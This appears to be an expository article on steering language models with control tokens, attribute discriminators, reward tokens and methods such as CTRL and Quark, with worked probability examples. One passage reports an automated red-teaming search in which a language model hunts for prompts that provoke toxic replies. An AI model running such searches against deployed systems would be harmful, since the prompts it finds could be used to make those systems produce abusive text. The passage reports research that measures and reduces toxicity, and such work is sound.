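# Steering language models toward external objectives: control tokens, attribute discriminators and their limits

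## Language models, conditioning and two kinds of target

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It can write text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. Steering the model means shifting those probabilities so that the output has a property the user wants, such as a cheerful tone or a medical subject. One method puts a label, or control token, before each training text, then supplies the label for the wanted property when the model writes. Another method leaves the language model unchanged and uses a second model, an attribute discriminator, to estimate how likely a text (or the start of one) is to have the wanted property. It then uses these estimates to reweight the language model's choice of words.

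Both methods work well for topic, sentiment and toxicity. Publishers and advertisers usually care about outcomes such as how many people click, share or buy. These outcomes occur after the text is published, and the same methods control them much less well. Explaining the difference requires a little probability theory and a careful definition of a property of a text.

### Predicting the next token

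Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the list of tokens, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, apply this to the string *abcababc*. The most common pair is *ab*, which becomes *d* and leaves *dcddc*. Then *dc* becomes *e*, which leaves *ede*. This shortens the string from eight symbols to three but adds two symbols to the alphabet. For English, the procedure yields tens of thousands of tokens, and most common words become single tokens.

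A language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for". With only four candidates, the probabilities are 0.44 for *all*, 0.33 for *the*, 0.15 for *your* and 0.08 for *that*. The model computes these from raw scores, or logits, which here are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Several steering methods work by adding to the raw scores.

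The program writes by sampling, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and computes new probabilities for the next token. If it draws *all*, the probability of *the* coming next is 0.77. Always taking the most likely token produces dull, repetitive prose, while unrestricted sampling occasionally picks a bizarre, very unlikely token. Most systems therefore use a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of *all* from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

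The chain rule of probability links single tokens to whole texts. If x is a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, then

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

where the upright bar means "given". The chance that the model continues the opening with *all the* is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Longer texts have tiny probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin get 0.000031 for "I want English food" from a small model of restaurant queries, and for this reason programs add logarithms instead of multiplying. The chain rule also puts a burden on anyone who wants to steer. A property of the whole text, such as its length or its tone, has to come about through choices that the program makes one token at a time.

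The simplest way to obtain the probabilities is to count. In the three sentences "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham", the word *I* occurs three times and *am* follows it twice, so p(am | I) = 2/3. Among all models that use only the previous word, the one with these ratios gives the three sentences the highest probability. Choosing a model this way is called maximum likelihood. Counting becomes unreliable for longer contexts because most of them never occur twice. A neural network is trained toward the same goal by gradually adjusting its weights to lower its average loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, so it does not measure whether the writing is good. If *all* came next in the example above, the loss would be −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If *that* came next, it would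 be 2.53.

What the loss does measure becomes clearer with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = the average of log [p(x) / q(x)] over texts x drawn from p.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that a model ends a review with *recommended* or *avoid* with equal probability, and that steering changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the steered model from the original is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence of the original from the steered model is about 0.51, so the order matters. Baptista and colleagues show that training by likelihood amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the distribution of the training data and that of the model. The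 model's weights affect this divergence only through the log probability that the model assigns to the data, which is what the loss measures. A well-trained model therefore approximates the process that produced its training text. If the data include labels, it approximates the relation between labels and text found there, however loose it is.

### Conditioning and Bayes' rule

Conditioning replaces p(x), the probability of a text, with p(x | c), its probability among texts with the label c. If one restaurant review in a hundred contains the word *inedible*, but one in ten one-star reviews does, conditioning on one star makes the word ten times as likely to appear. In the survey *Neural Language Generation*, Gârbacea and Mei (2020) write the conditional model as a product of token probabilities, each conditioned on c as well as the preceding tokens. The training loss uses the same conditional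 probabilities. CTRL, released by Nitish Keskar and colleagues in 2019, applied conditioning on a large scale, with control tokens for subjects and sources.

An ordinary prompt is a condition too. A question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue for the answer, makes *Charles* a likely next token because similar questions precede similar answers in the training text. Neither kind of condition guarantees a particular output. Gârbacea and Mei point out that a conditional model places no hard constraint on its output, unlike methods that force particular words to appear. For example, the model can still write a friendly review under a one-star label.

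Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability around:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / p(x).

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with five short film reviews, three negative and two positive, and the new text "predictable with no fun". Before anyone reads the new text, the odds are three to two that it is negative. Its words are also more typical of the negative reviews. Multiplying the share of each class by the probability of the words within that class gives 0.000061 for negative and 0.000032 for positive, so the text is nearly twice as likely to be negative as positive.

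For steering, a rearranged version is more useful:

p(x | c) = p(x) · [p(c | x) / p(c)].

The probability of a text given a label, p(x | c), equals the text's ordinary probability, p(x), multiplied by the ratio of its chance of earning the label, p(c | x), to the average chance, p(c). Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability 0.5. A classifier gives the first a 0.9 chance of being positive and the second a 0.3 chance, so the average is 0.6. Conditioning on "positive" raises the first output's probability to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 and lowers the second's to 0.25. Control tokens and discriminators aim at the same distribution here. Training with control tokens estimates p(x | c) directly, while a discriminator supplies p(c | x) for the calculation. With either method, conditioning changes the relative probabilities of two texts only to the extent that their chances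 of earning the label differ.

### Attributes and external metrics

That chance differs sharply for some targets and hardly at all for others. *CaM-Gen* (Goyal, Paneri and colleagues, 2020), a paper on writing toward engagement figures, distinguishes style, which shows in word choice, from metrics "that are not explicit in the text", such as comments, likes, shares and views. We can sharpen this distinction by asking whether the text determines the value and whether a reader can see the value on the surface.

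An attribute is a property that someone could judge from the text alone, such as topic, sentiment or length. An external metric is a number that arises outside the text and that the text only partly determines, such as sales of a product after an advertisement. In mixed cases, a target counts as an attribute if someone could judge it from the text alone. A target of either kind is likely to be harder to learn from examples if it depends on the consequences of wording, because a model trained on text picks up regularities in wording more readily.

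A toxicity classifier's score is an attribute, even though a separate program produces it, because a frozen copy of the classifier returns the same score for the same text every time. A reader can only roughly estimate the score from the text. Jurafsky and Martin note that such classifiers often flag harmless text in minority dialects, such as African American English, so a model steered by the score inherits the classifier's mistakes along with its good judgements.

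The classifier has to be frozen for the text alone to determine the score. Perspective, a toxicity scorer that Google's unit Jigsaw runs as an online service, has changed over the years while keeping its name. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) documents that when researchers used it in April 2023 to rescore stored outputs from HELM, a public benchmark of language models, the models' toxicity ranking changed although the outputs had not. Nobody will be able to repeat the measurement once the service ends. It will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

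The answers are reversed for a human toxicity rating. The value is highly visible, since the rater judges only the text. But the text does not fully determine it, because two people can disagree about whether the same joke is cruel. Written instructions and averaging over many raters remove most of this variation. It seems fair to call the rating a slightly noisy attribute, since the definition requires only that someone could judge the property from the text.

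Developers can train a model toward a target even when readers can't easily see whether a text meets it. One example is code that has to pass a fixed set of tests. If the tests and environment stay the same, the program's text fully determines the result, barring deliberate randomness. But the result can be hard to predict by reading the code, because a loop that runs one step too far may differ from a correct one by a single character. Developers can train toward passing code because a machine can check each attempt with little effort, as often as they like. Jurafsky and Martin describe a whole stage of modern training that relies on tasks with a clear right answer, such as mathematics and logic puzzles.

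A headline's click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the headline appeared on a screen, is an external metric. It depends partly on wording. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) reproduces a randomised test in which two headlines for the same article had rates of 1.20% and 0.27%. The rate also depends on the article, the picture beside it, the time of day and who is on the site. A reader can't tell how a headline will do just by looking at it, because people may dislike click-bait and still click on it.

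The boundary between an attribute and an external objective such as click rate depends partly on how much the measurement reflects factors outside the text, and on whether those factors can be held constant. An audience is arguably just a large panel of raters, and click rate would be an attribute too if that panel were fixed. But while a toxicity study can give each rater the same bare text and instructions, a website cannot show a headline twice to the same people in the same frame of mind, and it records their behaviour toward the whole page. Randomised tests reduce this difference by comparing headlines on the same article over the same period, though the results are still specific to that audience and time.

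Watch time, the number of seconds people spend on a video, depends less directly on the text. Viewers respond to more than the title and transcript, and a recommendation system determines who sees the video. Jung and An caution that such logs mix the effects of the creator, the period and the recommendations. A long average watch time may reflect a loyal following more than the wording.

At the far end, the metric has no connection to the text. Suppose that someone labels every document "high" or "low" by tossing a coin. Every text then has the same chance of the label "high", so p(c | x) equals p(c), the bracket in the rearranged Bayes' rule equals one, and p(x | c) equals p(x). A perfect model with unlimited data would write the same way under either label. A better steering method would not help, because no choice of words can affect the metric.

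Clicks, upvotes and sales depend on the text either weakly, as one cause among many, or indirectly, as when the wording affects which readers a recommender picks and those readers then decide the outcome. For such metrics the bracket differs from one, but often only slightly, which creates practical problems. How well can methods built for attributes steer a language model toward such a metric? Where control is poor, how much of the problem is due to the method, how much to the recorded outcomes it learns from, and how much to the limited influence of the words themselves?

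## Control tokens: training on labelled text

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on text labelled with control tokens. It was then the largest publicly downloadable language model. It is tiny by 2026 standards, but later work on control tokens still builds on its design.

### How CTRL works

The team, at the software company Salesforce, collected about 180 GB of text and kept 140 GB after filtering. It included Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, news articles, Amazon product reviews, posts from 45 Reddit forums, and smaller sets of translations and question-answer pairs. Each text's control token came from its source, such as *Books* for Gutenberg, *Reviews* for Amazon and *Horror* for a forum of horror stories, so nobody read the texts to label them.

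They then cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's token at the front of every sequence. A novel yields hundreds of sequences, so a passage from its middle chapters starts with *Books* just as its first page does. For a text x with control token c, the training loss is

loss = −[log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | x₁, c) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) + …]

Apart from the added c, this is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. It has no term that rewards output for matching the label, and no classifier checks the output.

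To generate text, the user supplies a control token and, optionally, a prompt. If the control token is *Horror* and the prompt is "A knife", the model computes the probabilities of the next token given *Horror*, *A* and *knife*. The sample that Keskar and colleagues print continues with "handle", and within a few sentences a spider is digging into a screaming woman's foot. With *Reviews* instead, the same model continues the prompt with "is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0 and a mention of a husband who cuts up his own meat. The control token influences every prediction, and the words already generated reinforce its effect. After that opening about a tool that does its job well, the model would probably continue with a product review even without the label.

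Users can combine control tokens. For example, *Reviews* followed by a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and a rating of 1.0 produced "a complete waste of money". Although the rating is a number, it behaves much like an attribute of the text, because reviewers usually explain their rating in the review and readers can often guess it from what they wrote.

For ordinary web pages the team used the page's URL as the label, so users can prompt the model with invented URLs. A made-up CNN URL about a US president meeting the British prime minister produced an article about George W. Bush when the date in it was 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018. A URL ending in "star-spotted" produced text about astronomy when the site was CNN, and about an actress out in New York when it was an entertainment site. The 2007 article has Bush meeting Tony Blair in September, almost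 three months after Blair left office. The label led the model to produce names that often occur together in the data, which is all that the training loss requires.

Keskar and colleagues also used the model to find which source a text most resembles. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) · p(c), so they computed the probability of the text under each source's label and ranked the sources. They gave every source the same prior probability p(c), because priors based on the amount of training data favoured the big sources too heavily. The sentence "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." was closest to a legal advice forum, and the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet was closest to Gutenberg. Small changes to a text can change the ranking. "Global warming is a lie" best matched a forum for unpopular opinions when it ended with a full stop, and a forum for simple explanations when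 it didn't. Keskar and colleagues warn that the ranking does not measure whether a statement is true.

The paper's evidence for control consists of sample outputs, which are striking but do not show how often the model follows a label.

### Why labels for style and source work

Training makes the model use the label because the label helps it predict. Suppose half of the training texts are product reviews and half are horror stories, and that 80% of the reviews but none of the stories open with the word *Rating*. Without a label, the model's best estimate of the probability that a text opens with *Rating* is 0.4. With the label, it can predict 0.8 for a review and 0 for a story. The average loss for predicting whether the first word is *Rating* then falls from 0.67 to 0.25. Training therefore strengthens the connections that carry information from the label to the prediction.

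The label helps the model most at the start of a text. After three sentences about a spider with burning tears, the text itself indicates horror, and the label adds little. This suits steering because a user who asks for a horror story has no text yet, so the label is the only clue to the genre.

How much a label helps the model predict the text depends on how much the labelled groups differ in their words, so labels assigned at random would not help. Texts from different sources differ greatly in vocabulary, layout, length and subject, starting from the first line.

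### Source labels in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. In 2025 several groups tested whether labels make this stage more efficient, which would help even developers who never use the labels for steering. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain (Wikipedia's, for instance) before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to do as well. A model trained only on labelled text, without the unlabelled final stage, scored 50.3% when tested without labels, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of data.

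One variant replaced each domain name with a random string, and the score stayed at 56.7%. The labels only had to show which documents belonged together, whatever the labels meant. Meaning probably does matter for labels that were not in the training data, like CTRL's made-up addresses, since a new random string would not be linked to any group of documents.

Gao and colleagues could also steer the finished model by putting a domain in front of its output. Wikipedia's domain made the output less toxic, and the reduction was larger in the model trained with domains than in an ordinary one. On a set of common-sense questions, the model trained with domains scored 60.9% when given a trivia site's domain first and 53.6% when given that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

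Other labels may not work as well. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. In each run, 90% of the documents carried a label, which was the full URL, a score for educational quality, or one of 576 combinations of topic and format. With URLs, the model needed only 60 billion tokens, 40% fewer, to match the ordinary model's final average on nine benchmarks. Quality scores and topic labels gave no speed-up. The saving with URLs reflects a modest difference in final scores, 47.8% against 46.7%, and appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%.

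The topic labels were still useful for steering. Fan and colleagues amplified them with a guidance weight, γ. At each step the program computes the logits with the label and without it, and then uses

logits without label + γ × (logits with label − logits without label).

A guidance weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and a larger weight exaggerates the label's effect. GPT-4o graded short continuations of history prompts for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance on a scale of 1 to 10. The model trained on topic labels scored 5.35 with no label, 5.23 with the label, and 7.15 with the label and a guidance weight of 1.5. On health prompts, the corresponding scores were 8.01, 8.26 and 9.07. The label alone therefore had little effect on these grades, which measure the quality of the text more than how well it matches the label.

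The label's effect is easier to see when the label doesn't match the prompt. Given a label for fashion blogs and the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because", the model continued with "of his taste in makeup" at a guidance weight of 2, and at 4 it gave his jewellery as the reason. Strong guidance kept the text on topic but made it inaccurate.

Labels other than URLs can also speed up training if they are detailed enough. Gao and colleagues had already found topic labels about as good as domains, using free descriptions of two or three words, such as "technology leader biography". Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, therefore tried finer labels in the setting of the earlier study that had found a benefit only from URLs. That study's quality score had taken only three values in practice. A two-digit version matched URLs, reaching the 100-billion-token baseline after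 60 billion tokens, and free topic descriptions reached it after 80 billion. The coarse versions again made no noticeable difference. This fits the account above, since finer labels can separate texts into groups with more distinctive wording.

URLs were also the only helpful labels that made the training loss fall noticeably faster. The researchers attribute this to copying, because a URL often contains words from the page's title, which the model can repeat. A lower loss on labelled text therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned anything general about a group.

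Shi, Cai and Yang (2024) had already criticised coarse labels for steering in *LiFi*. They point out that an ecstatic film review and one that recommends the film for killing time both get the label "positive", and that an article about an athlete's business plan belongs under both sports and business. They trained a classifier on labelled examples, used its scores as graded labels for a larger body of text, and trained small modules added to a language model to follow those labels. With neutral prompts and the target "positive", 99.2% of the outputs passed an automatic sentiment check, compared with 95.4% for the best rival method, but the rival's outputs scored better on an automatic measure of fluency.

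Labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied when this happens in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* by building an artificial language in which they knew the source of every sentence. Its grammar has five levels, each with two possible sets of rules, which makes 32 combinations. A label names the rules used at the first one, three or five levels, and half of the training sentences have no label. After training, the researchers gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

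| Levels named in the training labels | Prompt of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

To explain the collapse on short prompts, Higuchi and colleagues split the task in two. If x is the prompt, y its continuation and j a possible label, then

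p(y | x) = the sum over all labels j of p(j | x) · p(y | x, j).

Without a label, a model has to infer one from the prompt and continue accordingly. Training on labelled text teaches it to continue from a given label but gives it less training in inferring the label. Such training therefore helps when a long prompt makes the label obvious, but can hurt when a short prompt leaves it uncertain. This could explain why Fan and colleagues saw a benefit from URLs only with five worked examples, which make the prompt much longer. The gains in the table are at most seven points, while the worst loss is 81 points.

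People who steer with labels mostly avoid this problem because they supply the label themselves. In the same experiment, the models trained with labels predicted text much better when they were also given the label at test time.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a much larger use of the method, in an open model with 196 billion parameters from the Chinese company StepFun. Each pretraining text begins with a readable line giving its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict both this line and the text, and after that only the text. StepFun said it used the method to make learning more efficient, and did not mention steering.

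### Learned steering tokens

CTRL's labels must be in the training data from the start, and adding one later requires further training of the whole model. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training only the new token and leaving the model unchanged. Every token enters a language model as a vector, a long list of numbers. A steering token is an extra vector that stands for an instruction such as "Answer in French". It goes after the prompt, unlike CTRL's labels, which go before it.

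Training uses two copies of the same model. The teacher receives a question and the written instruction, while the student receives the question and the steering token. At each position in the answer, training adjusts the steering token's vector to reduce the KL divergence between the two copies' next-token probabilities. Each steering token gets 50,000 training examples, with ten wordings of the instruction so that the vector captures the request rather than one phrasing. After training, the word closest to the steering token for French is "French".

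To combine requests, the researchers train another token that means "and". The teacher receives two instructions, for example to answer in Spanish and to use 10 to 50 words. The student receives the two matching steering tokens with the "and" token between them. Only the "and" vector changes at this stage. The researchers leave four behaviours out of this training: German, title case, answers of 70 to 90 words and answers of three sentences. They use combinations that include one of these behaviours to test whether the "and" token combines requests in general.

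For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, these are the shares of answers that met every requirement:

| Method | Two requirements, both used in training | Two, at least one held out | Three, at least one held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Tokens and instructions together | 92.2% | 76.3% | 62.9% |
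| Activation steering | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations instead of its input. It produced mostly broken text when tested on exact word counts and capitalisation. The method is poorly suited to those targets, so the result may not carry over to softer ones such as tone.

The advantage of control tokens over written instructions is smaller than it appears in the table. With a single requirement, tokens scored 92.0% and instructions 91.7%. With three requirements, tokens alone did worse than instructions on three of seven models, although combining the two beat instructions alone on all seven. With four requirements, on a larger Qwen model, tokens alone fell to 53.5%, compared with 64.4% for instructions. Results with tokens also depended more on the order of the requests.

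Length, format and language are the easiest kind of attribute because a program can check them. Radevski and colleagues expect steering tokens to work for tone and style too, but they did not test this. During training, the teacher is the model itself following an instruction, so the token can convey only what the model could already do when asked. A token trained on the instruction "write a headline that many people will click" would reproduce the model's own idea of such a headline and contain no information about what people had clicked.

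### Instructions in place of fixed labels

For everyday attributes, a request in plain words, such as asking for a horror story, now does most of what CTRL's labels did. *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice* (2026) describes a shift in research from control codes (another name for control tokens) toward training models to follow instructions. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) prompts two general-purpose models with a single sentence asking for fluent English text with a given sentiment or topic, and a new attribute needs only a new word in that sentence.

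Instructions have not completely replaced control codes. *IFHierBench* (2026), a benchmark for following nested instructions, still lists control codes alongside instruction training as a way to make models follow constraints. Some researchers attach a code to the prompt, often in brackets. *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the most intuitive method and mentions its use in language teaching, where the program has to keep to selected grammar rules. A fixed code also avoids the problem that two wordings of the same instruction can produce different behaviour.

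For external metrics, the more important difference is that an instruction has to describe the property, while a control token only requires someone to have sorted the training texts. The random strings that Gao and colleagues used as labels worked without describing anything. Without knowing what successful texts have in common, developers can mark texts as good or bad according to a score, or by how much engagement they received, as Goyal and colleagues did in a baseline built on CTRL. But such a label can help the model predict the text only if the successful texts differ in wording from the rest.

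## Tokens that carry a score

Most of CTRL's labels name a kind of text, such as a product review or a horror story. A reward token is a control token that encodes a score or a band of scores. In training, it indicates how well the text after it scored on some measure. At generation, the user supplies the token for a high score to request text like the examples that scored well. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the training as imitating internet text conditioned on its scores. CTRL's star ratings were already similar to reward tokens.

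The model still learns by predicting the next token. The only new ingredient is a rule that turns a score into a token. With a scoring function R and a threshold t, the simplest rule is

c = *good* if R(x) ≥ t, and *bad* otherwise.

If a program computes R from the text alone, the chance that a text earns the label *good* is either one or zero. The rearranged Bayes' rule then becomes

p(x | *good*) = p(x) / p(*good*) if R(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

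A perfect model conditioned on *good* would never write a text that falls below the threshold. If a tenth of all texts pass, each of them becomes ten times as likely as it was without the label, which is the largest increase that any label covering a tenth of the data can produce.

### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this on three targets: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information and following the official style guide for Python code. For toxicity, a program splits every training document into sentences. Detoxify, a classifier trained on labelled online comments, estimates the probability that each sentence is toxic. The program puts *good* before the sentence if the probability is at most about 0.0006, and *bad* if it is higher. A document with an insult in its third sentence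 therefore has *good* before each of the first two sentences and *bad* before the third.

The training loss for a document with segments x¹, x², … and their tokens c¹, c², … is

loss = −log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …)

so the reward tokens are part of the text that the model has to predict. CTRL's loss covers only the words after the label. Here the model also learns to predict when a bad sentence is coming. The researchers leave a random 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's handling of ordinary text.

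The program starts each output with *good* and samples from there. In the toxicity and personal-information tasks, it then sets the probability of both reward tokens to zero, so *good* appears only once and has to influence the whole output. In the Python task, it blocks only *bad*, lets the model write *good* before each new line, and deletes these tokens afterwards.

CTRL attached one label to a whole source. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence or line worked substantially better, probably because most sentences in a document with one insult are harmless.

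The other two targets use different scorers. Scrubadub, a program that combines search patterns with a name recogniser, counts items such as email addresses, phone numbers and people's names. Another program, pycodestyle, counts style violations in each line of code. Both thresholds are zero, so one name or misplaced space makes the segment *bad*.

The models have 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and each one trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The data were 1.95 million documents of mixed text, or 1.5 million Python files for the style task. Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives that all use the same scores:

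| Method | Use of the scores |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | Puts *good* or *bad* before each segment |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest until the token budget is used up |
| Unlikelihood training | Trains normally on high-scoring segments and lowers the probability of the tokens in low-scoring ones |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies each segment's log probability by exp(R/β), so high-scoring segments count for more; β sets how much more |
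| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same with the advantage, which here is the segment's score minus the score that the network expected |

They drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same program that had scored the training text. They used the KL divergence between each model and a much stronger one, GPT-3 for ordinary text and Codex for code, as a rough measure of general ability. A lower divergence means the small model assigns higher probability to text the strong model generates.

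The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about thirteen times lower. Conditional training also had the best score on personal information. Filtering scored better on Python style, but of the five methods it reduced general ability the most on both personal information and Python. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both score and general ability in any of the three tasks. The two regression methods barely improved the scores, and unlikelihood training helped a lot only with toxicity.

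Conditional training had little effect on language understanding. After further training on eight standard tasks, the models from the toxicity experiment averaged 71.4 with reward tokens and 72.1 without, and those from the personal-information experiment averaged 72.5 and 72.1. But all five methods did worse than ordinary training at writing working programs, except that filtering matched it when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

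Filtering is a natural alternative to reward tokens because, as the formula above shows, discarding everything below the threshold and training on the rest targets the same distribution as conditioning on *good*, provided that both methods use the same threshold and score the same units of text. But a model trained on filtered data trains on less text and repeats it more often, while a model trained with reward tokens can also learn grammar and facts from the bad sentences.

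Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that provoke toxic replies, over ten rounds. The worst prompt it found for the ordinary model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the worst prompt it found for the conditionally trained model. But the replies were still getting more toxic for every method when the search ended, so a longer search would probably have found worse prompts.

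Models did better when feedback started early in training. On personal information, where a lower score is better, a model trained with reward tokens throughout scored 0.0013. The best score was 0.0018 for a model that had ordinary training on the first half of the data and feedback only on the second half. The gap was wider when feedback came only in the last tenth.

### Quark: sampling, sorting and repeating

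In these experiments both the text and the threshold stay fixed. The best that the token *good* can ask for is text like the better part of an existing collection. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, removed this limit by letting a finished model write its own training text, over and over. The method combines CTRL's control tokens with an idea from return-conditioned agents, which choose actions to match a requested total reward. For toxicity it works as follows:

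1. **Sample.** GPT-2 Large writes a continuation for each of 85,000 prompts.
2. **Score.** Perspective, the online toxicity scorer, rates each continuation from 0 (toxic) to 1 (not toxic).
3. **Sort.** A program ranks the continuations and cuts the ranking into five groups of equal size, called quantiles. Each quantile has its own reward token.
4. **Train.** The token goes in front of the prompt, and the model learns to predict the continuation.
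5. **Repeat.** The updated model writes new continuations with the top token in front of every prompt. These join the old ones, and the program sorts the whole pool again.

For a prompt x, a continuation y and the token r of its quantile, the training loss is

loss = −log p(y | r, x) + β × [the sum over all positions in y of KL(p₀ ‖ p)]

where p₀ is the original model's distribution over the next token and p is the new model's. The first term is ordinary conditional training. The second is a penalty that grows as the new model moves away from the original, and β, here 0.05, sets its strength. In a test on separate prompts the penalty made only a modest difference. Without it slightly less of the output was toxic, but the text was a little less fluent.

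Lu and colleagues compared Quark with the original model and with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model directly to raise its score. For sentiment, they trained separate models and used a sentiment classifier as the scorer.

| Measure | GPT-2 Large | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, prompts like those in training | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
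| The same, story-writing prompts | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity, prompts like those in training | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Positive continuations of neutral prompts | 50.0% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 0.0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. On the same sentiment test, CTRL produced positive continuations for 61.8% of neutral prompts and 18.9% of negative ones. Quark had an advantage on this test because the classifier that graded it had also supplied Quark's training scores.

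For toxicity, too, Perspective supplied the training scores and measured the result, so the comparison with human raters matters more than its small size suggests. The raters saw pairs of texts and could call them equal. They judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. On story-writing prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 15% of pairs and more toxic in 8%, but on prompts like those in training, both figures were 12%. Quark's lead over PPO in the first row of the table may therefore reflect a better fit to Perspective rather than text that people find less offensive.

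Repeated sampling raises the standard that the top reward token stands for. Suppose that the scores of the original model's continuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the model follows its reward tokens perfectly. The top fifth then starts at 0.80. A second batch of the same size, written after the top token, has scores between 0.80 and 1. When the program sorts both batches together, the top fifth of the pool starts at 0.93, and after a third batch it starts at 0.97. With one pass over fixed data, it would stay at 0.80.

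Real models follow their tokens less exactly, but the effect is still large. Lu and colleagues ran a version in which every new batch came from the original model, so the pool grew without getting better. That version had an 18.3% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation, compared with 3.5% for the full method on the same prompts. Conditioning on randomly chosen reward tokens during sampling also did much worse than always conditioning on the top one. For a fixed amount of training, more frequent sampling lowered toxicity further.

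The low-scoring text was useful here as well. When the researchers trained only on the top quantile, the chance of a toxic continuation fell to 1.4%. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the number of different two-word sequences relative to length, a measure of variety, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect the model overfitted to a small set of clean texts. Training on all five quantiles gives the model more varied text to learn from, and the tokens keep the worse text out of the output.

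### Marker tokens for safety in 2026

Recent work on safety often marks only the bad text and leaves the marker out of the prompt when the model is in use. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, inserting a warning token into harmful documents with a 5% chance at each position. The model learns to predict this token like any other, so its probability can be used to detect harmful text. During generation, a program keeps several candidate continuations and drops those after which the warning token has become likely. This procedure gave the safest output when the warnings had been in the data from the start. With ordinary sampling, models that trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the total were usually safer than those that saw warnings from the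 start. The training data also included rewritten documents and examples of refusals, so the effect of the warning token alone is hard to isolate.

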